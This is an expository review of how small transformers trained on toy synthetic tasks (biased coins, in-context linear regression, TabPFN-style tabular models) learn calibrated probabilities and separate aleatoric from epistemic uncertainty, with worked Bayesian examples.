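# Toy synthetic tasks for studying how models learn uncertainty

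## What uncertainty is, and why small artificial tasks are used to study it

A toy synthetic task is a small artificial prediction problem whose correct probabilities a researcher can calculate. Researchers write a program that generates data, such as simulated coin flips, train a small neural network on the data, and compare the network's probabilities with the calculated ones. They want to find out whether such networks learn the right probabilities, and whether anything inside them distinguishes uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. The network is usually a transformer, the design used in today's large language models, but far smaller than those models.

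A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, the loss is 1 bit; at 90% it is about 0.15 bits, and at 1% about 6.6 bits.

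The usual test of such probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without saying anything useful about tomorrow, for example by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Similarly, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that always reports the base rate is calibrated but ignores all the information the input carries about the outcome. Large language models do well on calibration after pretraining, their initial training on a large body of text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) calls them "remarkably well-calibrated" on question answering, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum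 and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining itself keeps miscalibration small.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and no further knowledge would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or training could reduce it.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown bias (its probability of landing heads), with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before the first flip, the right probability of heads is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads, the probability for the fair coin stays at 50%, as it would even after a thousand flips. The probability for the other coin rises to two thirds, and would reach 11/12 after ten heads in a row. A probability of 50% can therefore reflect chance alone or a mixture of chance and ignorance, and evidence changes it only in the second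 case.

Calibration cannot separate the two, as Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out. A predictor may output 50% because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails. Over a mixed batch of such coins half the flips come up heads, and the predictor passes the test although it is wrong about every single coin. What would help here is meta-level uncertainty: a model's estimate of how far its own stated probabilities may be from the true ones. (Johnson and colleagues turned this into a testable property, second-order calibration, which requires the estimated spread of the true probabilities around a prediction to match their actual spread.)

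Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what one considers knowable. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could, with a good enough calculation, predict the result with better than 50% accuracy, so what looked like chance would turn out to be ignorance. They conclude that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. People can argue indefinitely about which model to choose for a real event, but in a simulation the designer chooses the model, typically by treating the coin's bias as something to learn and the random number generator as chance.

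### Why log loss should lead to the right probabilities

The best possible predictor under log loss behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, even though the definition of log loss includes neither that rule nor any hidden quantities. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument for this.

For each training sequence, the designer draws a latent task θ (a hidden quantity such as a coin's bias) from a prior distribution p(θ), then uses θ to generate all the tokens in that sequence. The model receives the tokens but never θ.

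Now fix one beginning of a sequence, a prefix. Among all the sequences that start this way, the next token has some distribution p(next | prefix). If the model answers with the distribution q, its average loss at this point is

−Σ p(next | prefix) log q(next | prefix) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of p, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between p and q. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Since H(p) does not depend on q, the loss is lowest when q = p at every prefix.

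It remains to work out what p is. Sequences that share a prefix come from many different latent tasks, in proportions that follow from Bayes' rule: p(θ | prefix) is proportional to p(θ) × p(prefix | θ). Averaging over them gives

p(next | prefix) = Σ p(next | θ, prefix) × p(θ | prefix), summed over θ.

The posterior predictive distribution gives the probabilities for the next observation, averaged over every latent task. Each task is weighted by its prior probability and by how well it fits the observations so far. Bayes' rule comes in through how the designer generated the data, and the network only has to fit the data.

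Suppose the coin's probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior, and 32 flips have produced 5 heads. The probability of such a sequence is θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, and rescaling this curve so that its area is 1 gives the posterior distribution, Beta(6, 28). Its mean is 6/34, or about 0.18, which is the right probability of heads on flip 33. In general, this probability is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. The raw share of heads, 5/32, is a little lower because the uniform prior pulls the estimate slightly toward one half.

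Counting also gives 6/34. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 32 is equally likely, so about 30,000 of a million training sequences have exactly 5 heads in their first 32 flips. About 5,300 of those continue with heads. A network that predicts any probability of heads other than 6/34, about 0.18, on these sequences has a higher expected loss than necessary.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on flips of coins with uniformly distributed bias, then gave it a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros. They sampled many continuations and treated the share of ones in each completed sequence as one draw of the bias. The draws closely followed the posterior, Beta(6, 28). This is better evidence of uncertainty about the bias than a correct probability for the next flip, which would also be 0.18 if the bias were known to be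 exactly 6/34.

The argument, however, assumes unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimization. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) note in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that it identifies the best function but leaves open whether any particular kind of network can represent or learn it. The argument also doesn't constrain the network's predictions for prefixes that never occur in training.

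### Splitting the total

Given a posterior over latent tasks, one can put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents the standard way of doing so, which uses entropy:

- total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies, taken over the possible tasks;
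- epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

If a coin's bias θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with bias θ has entropy −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ), which averages 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, over all θ. The difference, about 0.28 bits, is the epistemic uncertainty.

These quantities are also log losses. Someone who knew the bias of each coin would lose 0.72 bits per flip on average, while someone who didn't would lose 1 bit on the first flip. The extra 0.28 bits come from not knowing the bias. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) proves in general that the extra log loss from not knowing the task equals the mutual information between task and outcome, which is another name for the difference above.

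| What is known about the coin | Probability of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every bias is equally likely | 0.50 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same, after 5 heads in 32 flips | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why some researchers distrust the entropy split. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) found several incoherencies in these measures and questioned whether the total should be divided into two summands. One complaint, repeated in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance. The uniform prior seems to express the most ignorance about a coin, yet it scores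 0.28, while a choice between two trick coins scores 1. The score correctly measures how much knowing the coin's bias would help predict the next flip. It is low for the uniform prior because many coins under that prior are close to fair, and knowing the bias of a nearly fair coin helps very little. Whether to call this quantity "ignorance" is a matter of definition that the field has not settled.

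Researchers also disagree about whose uncertainty to measure. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, observe that no definition of the two kinds of uncertainty is universally accepted. Some definitions count only the spread of plausible answers given the data, while others count how far the predictor is from the truth. Wizgall and colleagues propose to include both. Suppose a badly trained network still outputs 50% after the 5 heads in 32 flips. Its expected loss on the next flip is 1 bit. Of this, 0.65 bits come from chance, 0.02 from ignorance that even the best predictor would have after 32 flips, and the remaining 0.33 from the network's own error. If epistemic uncertainty is defined by spread alone, it is only 0.02 bits, which leaves out the network's large error. Under their definition it is 0.35 bits,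 because that error is included.

The transformer outputs only the total uncertainty. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, recover the epistemic part from how the predictions change as the sequence grows. They record the change Δₖ in the predicted probability at each flip k, average k²Δₖ² over the n flips so far, and divide by n. The result approximates the variance of the posterior over the bias. They weight Δₖ² by k² because even an ideal predictor's changes shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k. For a coin known to be fair, the predicted probability never changes, so the estimate is correctly zero.

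### Ignorance about the prompt and ignorance in the weights

In the coin task, each sequence uses a new coin, so the network can't have learned that coin's bias during training and has to infer it from the prompt. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model adapting to a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

A model may also not know a fixed fact, such as a person's birthday, because it did not learn it in training. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A person's birthday is the same in every document that states it correctly, and a model can give it without being told only if the date is stored in its weights. Reading other people's birthdays in the prompt would not help.

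A model reading real text may be uncertain because it doesn't know the latent task behind the text, or because its weights lack the relevant knowledge. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reproduces both situations in a small artificial language, where some word pairs behave the same way in all sequences and others change from one sequence to the next. Most toy tasks isolate one of the two. Regression from examples in the prompt, secret mappings and hidden states test ignorance about the latent task, while invented biographies test gaps in the knowledge stored in the weights.

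The log-loss argument applies directly only to the latent task. With unlimited training data, the best predictor has seen every stable fact and is never unsure of a birthday. A real model is uncertain about birthdays because its data and training are limited, and the argument assumes they are not. Defining what a model should answer about a fact it saw once or never requires a broader ideal, a learner that starts out uncertain about the stable facts too and updates on the whole training set. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes such a learner, with unknown quantities for each document and another that all documents share. The learner bases each prediction on every earlier document as well as the current one.

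Methods built for one kind of ignorance can easily miss the other. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of a network and measure where they disagree. Fortini and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about the trained network, not uncertainty about the latent task. Two copies that have both learned the coin task perfectly will both predict 50% before the first flip, but their agreement doesn't show whether the coin's bias is known. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers have looked for epistemic uncertainty mostly in the weights and have neglected the uncertainty that a clarification or an example in the prompt could resolve.

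The separation is not strict in practice. A user can paste a missing birthday into the prompt, and a network may have learned to rely on its weights even where the prompt holds better evidence. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that making real language models memorize more information in their weights could override what they would otherwise have learned from the prompt.

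### What natural text cannot provide

Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with a Swedish lake. The sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so some uncertainty is right, but nobody knows the correct probabilities for the words that could follow. A passage of more than a few words tends to occur only once, with one continuation, and a single outcome is not enough to determine its probability.

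Average loss doesn't show how close a model is to the true probabilities either, because, as Dai and colleagues stress, it adds the model's error to the uncertainty that no model could remove. A loss of about 0.72 bits per flip on long sequences from the coin task is nearly perfect, but we can tell only because we know the lowest achievable loss. We don't know that minimum for English text. Johnson and colleagues go further and argue that it is in general impossible to tell from single answers to questions how close a model is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about them.

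One partial remedy is to ask many people the same question and use the spread of their answers, but the resulting probabilities are estimates from a limited number of annotators and can depend on the instructions they received. Another, used by Ahdritz and colleagues, is to treat a larger language model's predictions as a proxy for the truth. If the small model's next-token prediction was uncertain and the large model's was confident, they classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both predictions were uncertain, they classed it as roughly aleatoric. They acknowledge that the large model also lacks some knowledge, so this method can misclassify epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

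An artificial task removes the problem because its designer controls how the data is generated. The designer chooses the prior (which latent tasks occur and how often), the amount of noise, and how many times each fact appears in the training data. If training uses only a short list of latent tasks, that list becomes a prior of its own, called the memorizing prior. The designer also controls what can be memorized. Storing a coin's bias is no use to the model if every sequence uses a new coin, whereas a fixed table of facts can only be learned by memorizing it. Natural text allows none of this control, and Agarwal and colleagues add that large models are too entangled with their training data for anyone to separate calculation from recall.

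Artificial data can look realistic. Dai and colleagues generate short memos in plain English about, for example, a company's debts and cash flow. They use a simulated world in which they can compute the exact chance of default, which is 12.3% for one memo. The model reads a memo, along with other memos whose outcomes are given, and has to estimate the company's chance of default. Most work on how networks learn uncertainty uses much simpler data, where the mathematics is easier and the networks are small enough to train many times.

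The value of such an experiment depends on the answers to three questions. The easiest is whether the network's output is correct on new sequences from the same source as the training data. By the log-loss argument it should be, so a failure suggests a problem with the network or its training.

It is harder to say whether the output stays right on unfamiliar data, partly because "right" can mean more than one thing there. Suppose the training coins had probabilities of heads between 0 and 0.5, all equally likely, and the test coin lands heads 32 times in a row. Exact inference under the training prior gives a probability of heads of about 0.49, because that prior excludes any value above 0.5. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the answer would be about 0.97. A network that outputs 0.49 has therefore made the correct inference from its training prior, but its estimate is almost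 certainly far too low for this coin.

It is unclear whether the finding holds in language models, whose training distribution nobody has written down. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the same uniformly biased coins. They expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but list several things that could prevent a large model from doing so: too little data, too little capacity, imperfect optimization, and prompts unlike anything in training.

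## Regression from examples in the prompt: does the model give the right error bars?

In regression the model predicts a number rather than one of the coin task's two outcomes, and the correct answer is a best guess with an error bar around it. Researchers often use linear regression to study in-context learning because exact formulas give both the best guess and the error bar.

Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new input x whose y the model has to predict. For each prompt, the designer draws a new weight vector w, the latent task, and computes every output as y = w·x + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². In one dimension, w is the slope of a line through the origin.

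### The correct error bar

Suppose σ² is the same in all prompts, and each component of w has the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the earlier inputs, and y the vector of earlier outputs. The posterior over w is then normal, with

covariance S = (I + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ and mean m = S Xᵀy/σ².

The posterior predictive distribution for the new output is normal too, with

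mean m·x and variance xᵀSx + σ².

The term xᵀSx is the epistemic part, which shrinks as examples accumulate, and σ² is the aleatoric part. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) shows that the mean is the prediction of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero.

Take one dimension, noise variance 0.25 and a single example, (1, 1). The posterior variance of the slope is 1/(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.2, and its mean is 0.2 × 1/0.25 = 0.8. The slope is below 1 because the prior pulls it toward zero. The predictions are:

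| New input x | Mean | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 2.05 |

An error in the slope shifts the prediction three times as far at x = 3 as at x = 1, so the slope's variance adds nine times as much to the variance of the prediction. At x = 0 the slope has no effect on the prediction, and all the uncertainty comes from chance. A second example would cut the slope's variance from 0.2 to 0.11 if it were at x = 1, or to 0.02 if it were at x = 3.

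The outputs do not appear in the variance formula. If the example had been (1, 5), the mean slope would be 4, but the error bars would be the same. When the noise level is fixed, a network can therefore produce perfect error bars from the inputs alone. If the noise level varies from prompt to prompt, the network must also estimate it from the scatter of the outputs.

The early work on this task scored point predictions and did not examine error bars. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on such prompts in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* and found that their predictions matched those of least squares. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* which algorithm such networks resemble. The best point prediction under squared error is the posterior predictive mean, so a network can get the best possible score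 by predicting 2.4 at x = 3, whether the right variance there is 0.25 or 2.05.

### A network that outputs its own error bars

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a transformer to output two numbers at each step, a mean ŷ and a standard deviation σ̂. The training loss was

log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)²/(2σ̂²).

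This is the log loss of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, up to a constant. The first term penalizes wide error bars, and the second penalizes narrow ones when the prediction misses. For any ŷ, the σ̂² that minimizes the expected loss is the expected squared error. In the example above, the expected loss at x = 3 is 0.86 for the correct standard deviation of 1.43. A network that accounted for the noise but not for uncertainty about the slope would output a standard deviation of 0.5, and its expected loss would be 3.41.

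The inputs had eight dimensions, and each prompt contained up to 100 pairs. The noise level varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation usually near 1, so each latent task consisted of a weight vector w and a noise level. Given the prompt, the correct variance is again the sum of the expected squared error in w·x and the expected noise variance, but the network outputs only the total.

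Liu and colleagues drew a pool of either 4,096 or 65,536 tasks and trained only on those, generating new inputs and noise each time. Training ran for 200,000 batches of 64 sequences, so each task in the smaller pool appeared about 3,100 times. They tested on new tasks drawn from the original continuous distribution.

On these familiar tasks, both the squared error and the average σ̂ were close to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss. The two predictors' error bars were also similar on individual prompts, where errors can't cancel out as they can in an average, and were closer for the larger pool. The result is most informative for prompts with fewer than eight pairs, because least squares can fit those examples perfectly, leaving no scatter from which to estimate the noise. Good error bars for these prompts have to come from what the network learned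 about typical tasks during training.

They also proved a bound for familiar data. If a network trains on n sequences of T pairs each and can look back over at most S pairs, its average loss exceeds that of the best transformer of the same design by at most about √(min{S, T}/(nT)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

**Task shift.** They then tested on tasks whose typical noise level was about 0.5, 2 or 4 instead of 1. The Bayes-optimal predictor kept its training prior, which was now wrong, but its error bars still moved toward the right size as examples accumulated. At a noise level of 4, the formulas give a noise estimate of about 2 after ten examples and about 3.4 after a hundred. The transformers' error bars differed from the Bayes-optimal ones, especially for larger shifts and for the smaller pool of training tasks. At a noise level of 4, the transformer trained on 4,096 tasks gave error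 bars that were roughly right for data like its training data.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs x come from a new distribution but the tasks do not change. The formulas above hold for any inputs, so they still give the correct answer. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz had already found that transformers' point predictions fail when the shift is severe. They trained on ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero. When they moved the centre to 2 in every coordinate, the transformers got somewhat worse, and at 4 they no longer learned from the examples. Liu and colleagues made their network more robust by varying the spread of the inputs along each axis from one training sequence to the next. On all four new input distributions they tested, including one with rotated axes, its means and error bars were both closer to optimal than those of a network trained in the ordinary way.

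**Longer and shorter prompts.** A network trained on prompts with at most 44 pairs gave nearly optimal error bars on prompts with up to 100, if it had no positional encoding (extra input that marks each token's place in the sequence). With the standard encoding, performance dropped sharply beyond 44 pairs. When trained on 45 to 100 pairs, even the network without the encoding did worse on prompts with fewer than 20, probably because the prior matters little in long prompts and so training on them taught the network little about it.

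### Why the right output does not reveal the method

Liu and colleagues conclude from the task-shift results that their transformer does not perform Bayesian inference, although it is nearly optimal on familiar data. They present this as a disagreement with Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal's *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), which interprets close agreement with the Bayes-optimal predictor as a sign that the network does perform Bayesian inference.

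The log-loss argument applies only to the network's outputs on prompts that can occur in training, and doesn't establish how the network computes them. In the regression task with a fixed noise level, if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, XᵀX is roughly n times the identity matrix after n examples, and the epistemic variance is close to |x|²/(1 + n/σ²). A network could therefore get nearly correct error bars by counting the examples and measuring the length of x, without computing S. This shortcut would fail badly on prompts whose inputs all lie along one direction. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that simplified transformers do take such a shortcut, storing the typical covariance of the training inputs in their weights.

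Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, gives a simpler example in an undated note, *A Research Question*. A network trains on sequences of heads and tails in which heads has probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Huszár asks what the network will predict on a long sequence in which heads has probability 1/2.

Exact inference does poorly here. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. With 55 heads in 100 flips, the odds are already 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, and the prediction is almost 2/3. As the counts drift, the prediction swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Either prediction has an average log loss of 1.08 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a constant answer of 1/2. A network that gave the constant answer would beat exact Bayesian inference, and training would hardly have discouraged it, because only about 2 in 10,000 training sequences of 100 flips contain exactly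 50 heads, and fewer than one in 10²⁷ sequences of 1,000 flips contain exactly 500. The note leaves open what a real network would do.

The stronger claim, that Liu and colleagues' transformer was not doing Bayesian inference, is harder to establish. Their reference predictor used the continuous distribution of tasks as its prior, but the network saw only the tasks in its pool. Under their sampling scheme, a pool of either size is unlikely to contain any noise level above 2. If it contains none, exact inference with the pool as the prior could never arrive at a noise level of 4, and its error bars would be far too narrow, much like those of the network trained on 4,096 tasks. That network may therefore have been close to Bayesian, but with a different prior from the reference predictor's. This explanation works less well for the larger pool, because training on it moved the network toward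 the correct value even though it would have added few high noise levels.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. In training, tasks with positive weights always had noise levels from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.5 to 0.7, and tasks with negative weights had levels from 0.3 to 0.5 or from 0.7 to 0.9. The test swapped the pairing. After about 20,000 training steps, the network's σ̂ fell within the correct set of ranges for 80% of the swapped tasks. This figure fell steadily with further training, and most of the errors followed the training pairing. Liu and colleagues describe this as a loss of generalization caused by growing confidence in the training prior. But that prior gives the swapped combinations zero probability, so exact inference would also rule them out, and the decline may partly reflect the network becoming more Bayesian.

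### How attention layers could compute a variance

Whether a transformer can carry out the exact calculation is a separate question from what trained networks do. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, answer it by constructing suitable weights. They work with Gaussian process regression, which extends the linear task to curves. The kernel, a function κ(x, x′), specifies how strongly the unknown curve's values at inputs x and x′ vary together. For a line with slope prior N(0, 1), the kernel is the product x·x′.

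Let G be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of earlier inputs, and k the vector of kernel values between the earlier inputs and the new one. The predictive distribution has

mean kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

The first two terms of the variance give the uncertainty before any examples, and the last term is the amount by which the examples reduce it. One procedure can compute the mean and this reduction, because both require the same operation, applied to the outputs y for the mean and to k for the reduction.

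The procedure avoids inverting the matrix by making repeated corrections. It starts from a prediction of zero at every input and measures how far the current predictions are from the targets. It then adjusts the prediction at each input, giving more weight to errors at inputs with high kernel values, and repeats. An attention layer can do one such round, because attention computes sums over earlier tokens weighted by similarity. For the single example (1, 1), with a step size of 0.5, the predictions at x = 3 develop as follows:

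| Rounds | Estimated slope | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.27 | 2.43 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.05 |

The error shrinks by a constant factor per round, here 0.375, so it falls exponentially with the number of layers. In this example, a network with too few layers would give error bars too wide. A small final network converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a row of intervals, or bins, which approximate the predictive distribution.

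The construction also predicts when such a network should fail on longer prompts. The largest safe step size is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so a step size that works for the training prompts can make the corrections overshoot on longer ones. Dividing the attention weights by their sum, as standard transformers do, removes this problem. Kang and colleagues trained networks with and without this normalization on prompts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on prompts of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, errors rose sharply without normalization but stayed stable with it.

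The paper explicitly presents this as an existence result, showing that attention layers can compute a correct variance but not that ordinary training finds these weights. The experiments go a little further, since networks with the same restricted design but freely trained weights also improved with more layers and more bins.

### From simulated data to real tables

Liu and colleagues used unfamiliar tasks to make the network fail, but prior-data fitted networks are meant for data outside their training set. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, who introduced these networks in 2021, start from a prior over datasets, simulate many datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict a held-out output from the other examples. By the same log-loss argument as for coins, the network's output should approach the posterior predictive distribution. At test time, the user supplies a dataset as the prompt.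 According to Kang and colleagues, Müller and colleagues reported 95% intervals virtually indistinguishable from the correct ones for Gaussian process regression, which has an exact answer to compare against.

The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables of data. Each row is one example, with several columns as the input and one as the output. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's developers train it only on synthetic tables, which they generate from random cause-and-effect models. The study then applies TabPFN to real measurements without retraining it.

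The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. Version 2 handled 10,000 and, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), was the first model of its kind to beat well-tuned gradient-boosted trees, long the standard method for tables. The latest version, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), came out in September 2026 and accepts a million rows. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, reports that this version ranks first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which scores whole predictive distributions.

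Nobody knows the correct posterior for a real dataset, so researchers test coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's intervals. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN and similar models on 81 real regression datasets. Without any correction, the models' 90% intervals generally contained close to 90% of the outcomes, and they were narrower than the intervals from the conventional methods tested. This is strong evidence that error bars learned from simulated data can carry over to real data, at least when the simulations are varied enough.

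However, average coverage, like calibration, can be right even when intervals are too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others. Zhao and colleagues therefore also searched each dataset for a region of inputs with poor coverage. Every model's coverage was lower there than on average, though only slightly for TabPFN-3.5. Coverage errors tended to be larger when there were few training rows per column. Accurate predictions did not guarantee reliable intervals.

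With simulated test data, one can check coverage at each input. Park, Park and Chang (2026) did this for TabPFN-3 on nine artificial tasks in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*. On a fast-oscillating sine curve with skewed noise, the model was somewhat overconfident: a prediction region had to contain about 96.8% of its predicted probability to capture 95% of the outcomes. They corrected such errors by setting aside some labelled examples and adjusting the regions until they covered the right share of those examples. With 1,536 examples, using 512 in the prompt and 1,024 for the correction gave better coverage than putting them all in the prompt. On their much larger set of real data, Zhao and colleagues found that such corrections helped TabPFN-like models little and did not reliably repair the poorly covered regions.

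Coverage also doesn't show how much of a model's uncertainty is about the underlying function and how much comes from variability in the outcomes. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that TabPFN's predictive distribution combines the two. In the one-dimensional example, this would be like knowing the total, 2.05, but not its parts, 1.8 and 0.25.

### Inferring the prior from other datasets

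A prior-data fitted network has its prior built into its weights, so changing the prior normally means retraining. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) supplies the prior through the prompt instead. Each prompt contains 20 complete datasets of 50 pairs each, followed by the dataset of interest. The 20 datasets have different regression weight vectors, all drawn from the same prior. In the basic version, each component of the weight vector has the prior N(μ, 1), where μ is drawn once per prompt from the range −8 to 8, and the noise variance is 0.25.

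Knowing μ greatly reduces the variance of predictions when there are few examples. In one dimension, the variance of the first prediction at x = 1 is 1.25 if μ is known and about 22.6 if it is not. The other datasets show which slopes are typical, even though they do not contain the slope of interest.

Zhu and colleagues compared the network with hierarchical Bayesian inference, which uses the same datasets to estimate both μ and the weights. The two gave nearly identical predictive distributions when μ was within the training range. A network could also use the extra datasets more crudely, by treating all the pairs as examples of a single task. In a variant with yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers kept the dataset of interest fixed and changed only the datasets before it. The network's predictions stayed much closer to those of correct inference than to those of an analysis that pooled all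 the data.

They also tested the network outside its training range, which provides the kind of evidence needed in the dispute over method. When they gave the weights a prior with heavier tails (more extreme values) than in training, the network's accuracy broke down at about the same point as hierarchical inference restricted to the training range. They take this as strong evidence that the network learned a mechanism consistent with hierarchical inference. But when μ lay outside its training range and examples were few, the network predicted more accurately than hierarchical inference, whose prior excluded the true value. The network was therefore not following its training prior exactly in that case.

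Their test on real data, in which the network predicted air temperatures from place, time and elevation, shows that such error bars can fail badly. When they trained on all of 2019 and tested on 2020, adding two datasets from the same region but other periods improved the average log loss from −2.00 to −2.31. (Lower is better, and log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) When they trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half, adding the datasets worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. On held-out data from just before the split, the extra datasets had improved the loss from −1.28 to −2.06, so someone relying on the usual check would have chosen the network that failed.

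## Regression with a limited set of training tasks: which prior does the model learn?

Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed pool of regression tasks, so their networks' error bars could have reflected either that pool or the continuous distribution it was drawn from. An earlier experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) separates these two possibilities.

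Before training, they drew a fixed list of M weight vectors from an eight-dimensional normal distribution, where M is the task diversity. For each training sequence, they picked one vector from the list at random and generated 16 input-output pairs with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. Each task therefore appeared many times during training, always with new data.

Two predictors serve as references. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start from different priors:

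- The memorizing predictor uses the memorizing prior, in which the M training vectors are equally likely and nothing else is possible. Its estimate is a weighted average of those vectors, in which vector w has a weight proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)²/(2σ²)).
- The generalizing predictor uses the generalizing prior, the normal distribution that produced the list. Its estimate is the ridge regression formula from the previous section.

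The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor is the best possible on new tasks from the normal distribution.

### Confident errors under the memorizing prior

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Suppose the training list has only two slopes, −1 and +1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has a true slope of 0.3. Every observation is at x = 1 and equals its expected value, y = 0.3.

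Slope +1 misses each observation by 0.7 and slope −1 misses it by 1.3. Each observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by exp((1.69 − 0.49)/0.5), or about 11. The table gives each predictor's slope estimate and its standard deviation.

| Observations | Odds for +1 over −1 | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 0.83 ± 0.55 | 0.24 ± 0.45 |
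| 4 | 15,000 to 1 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.24 |
| 10 | 26 billion to 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.16 |

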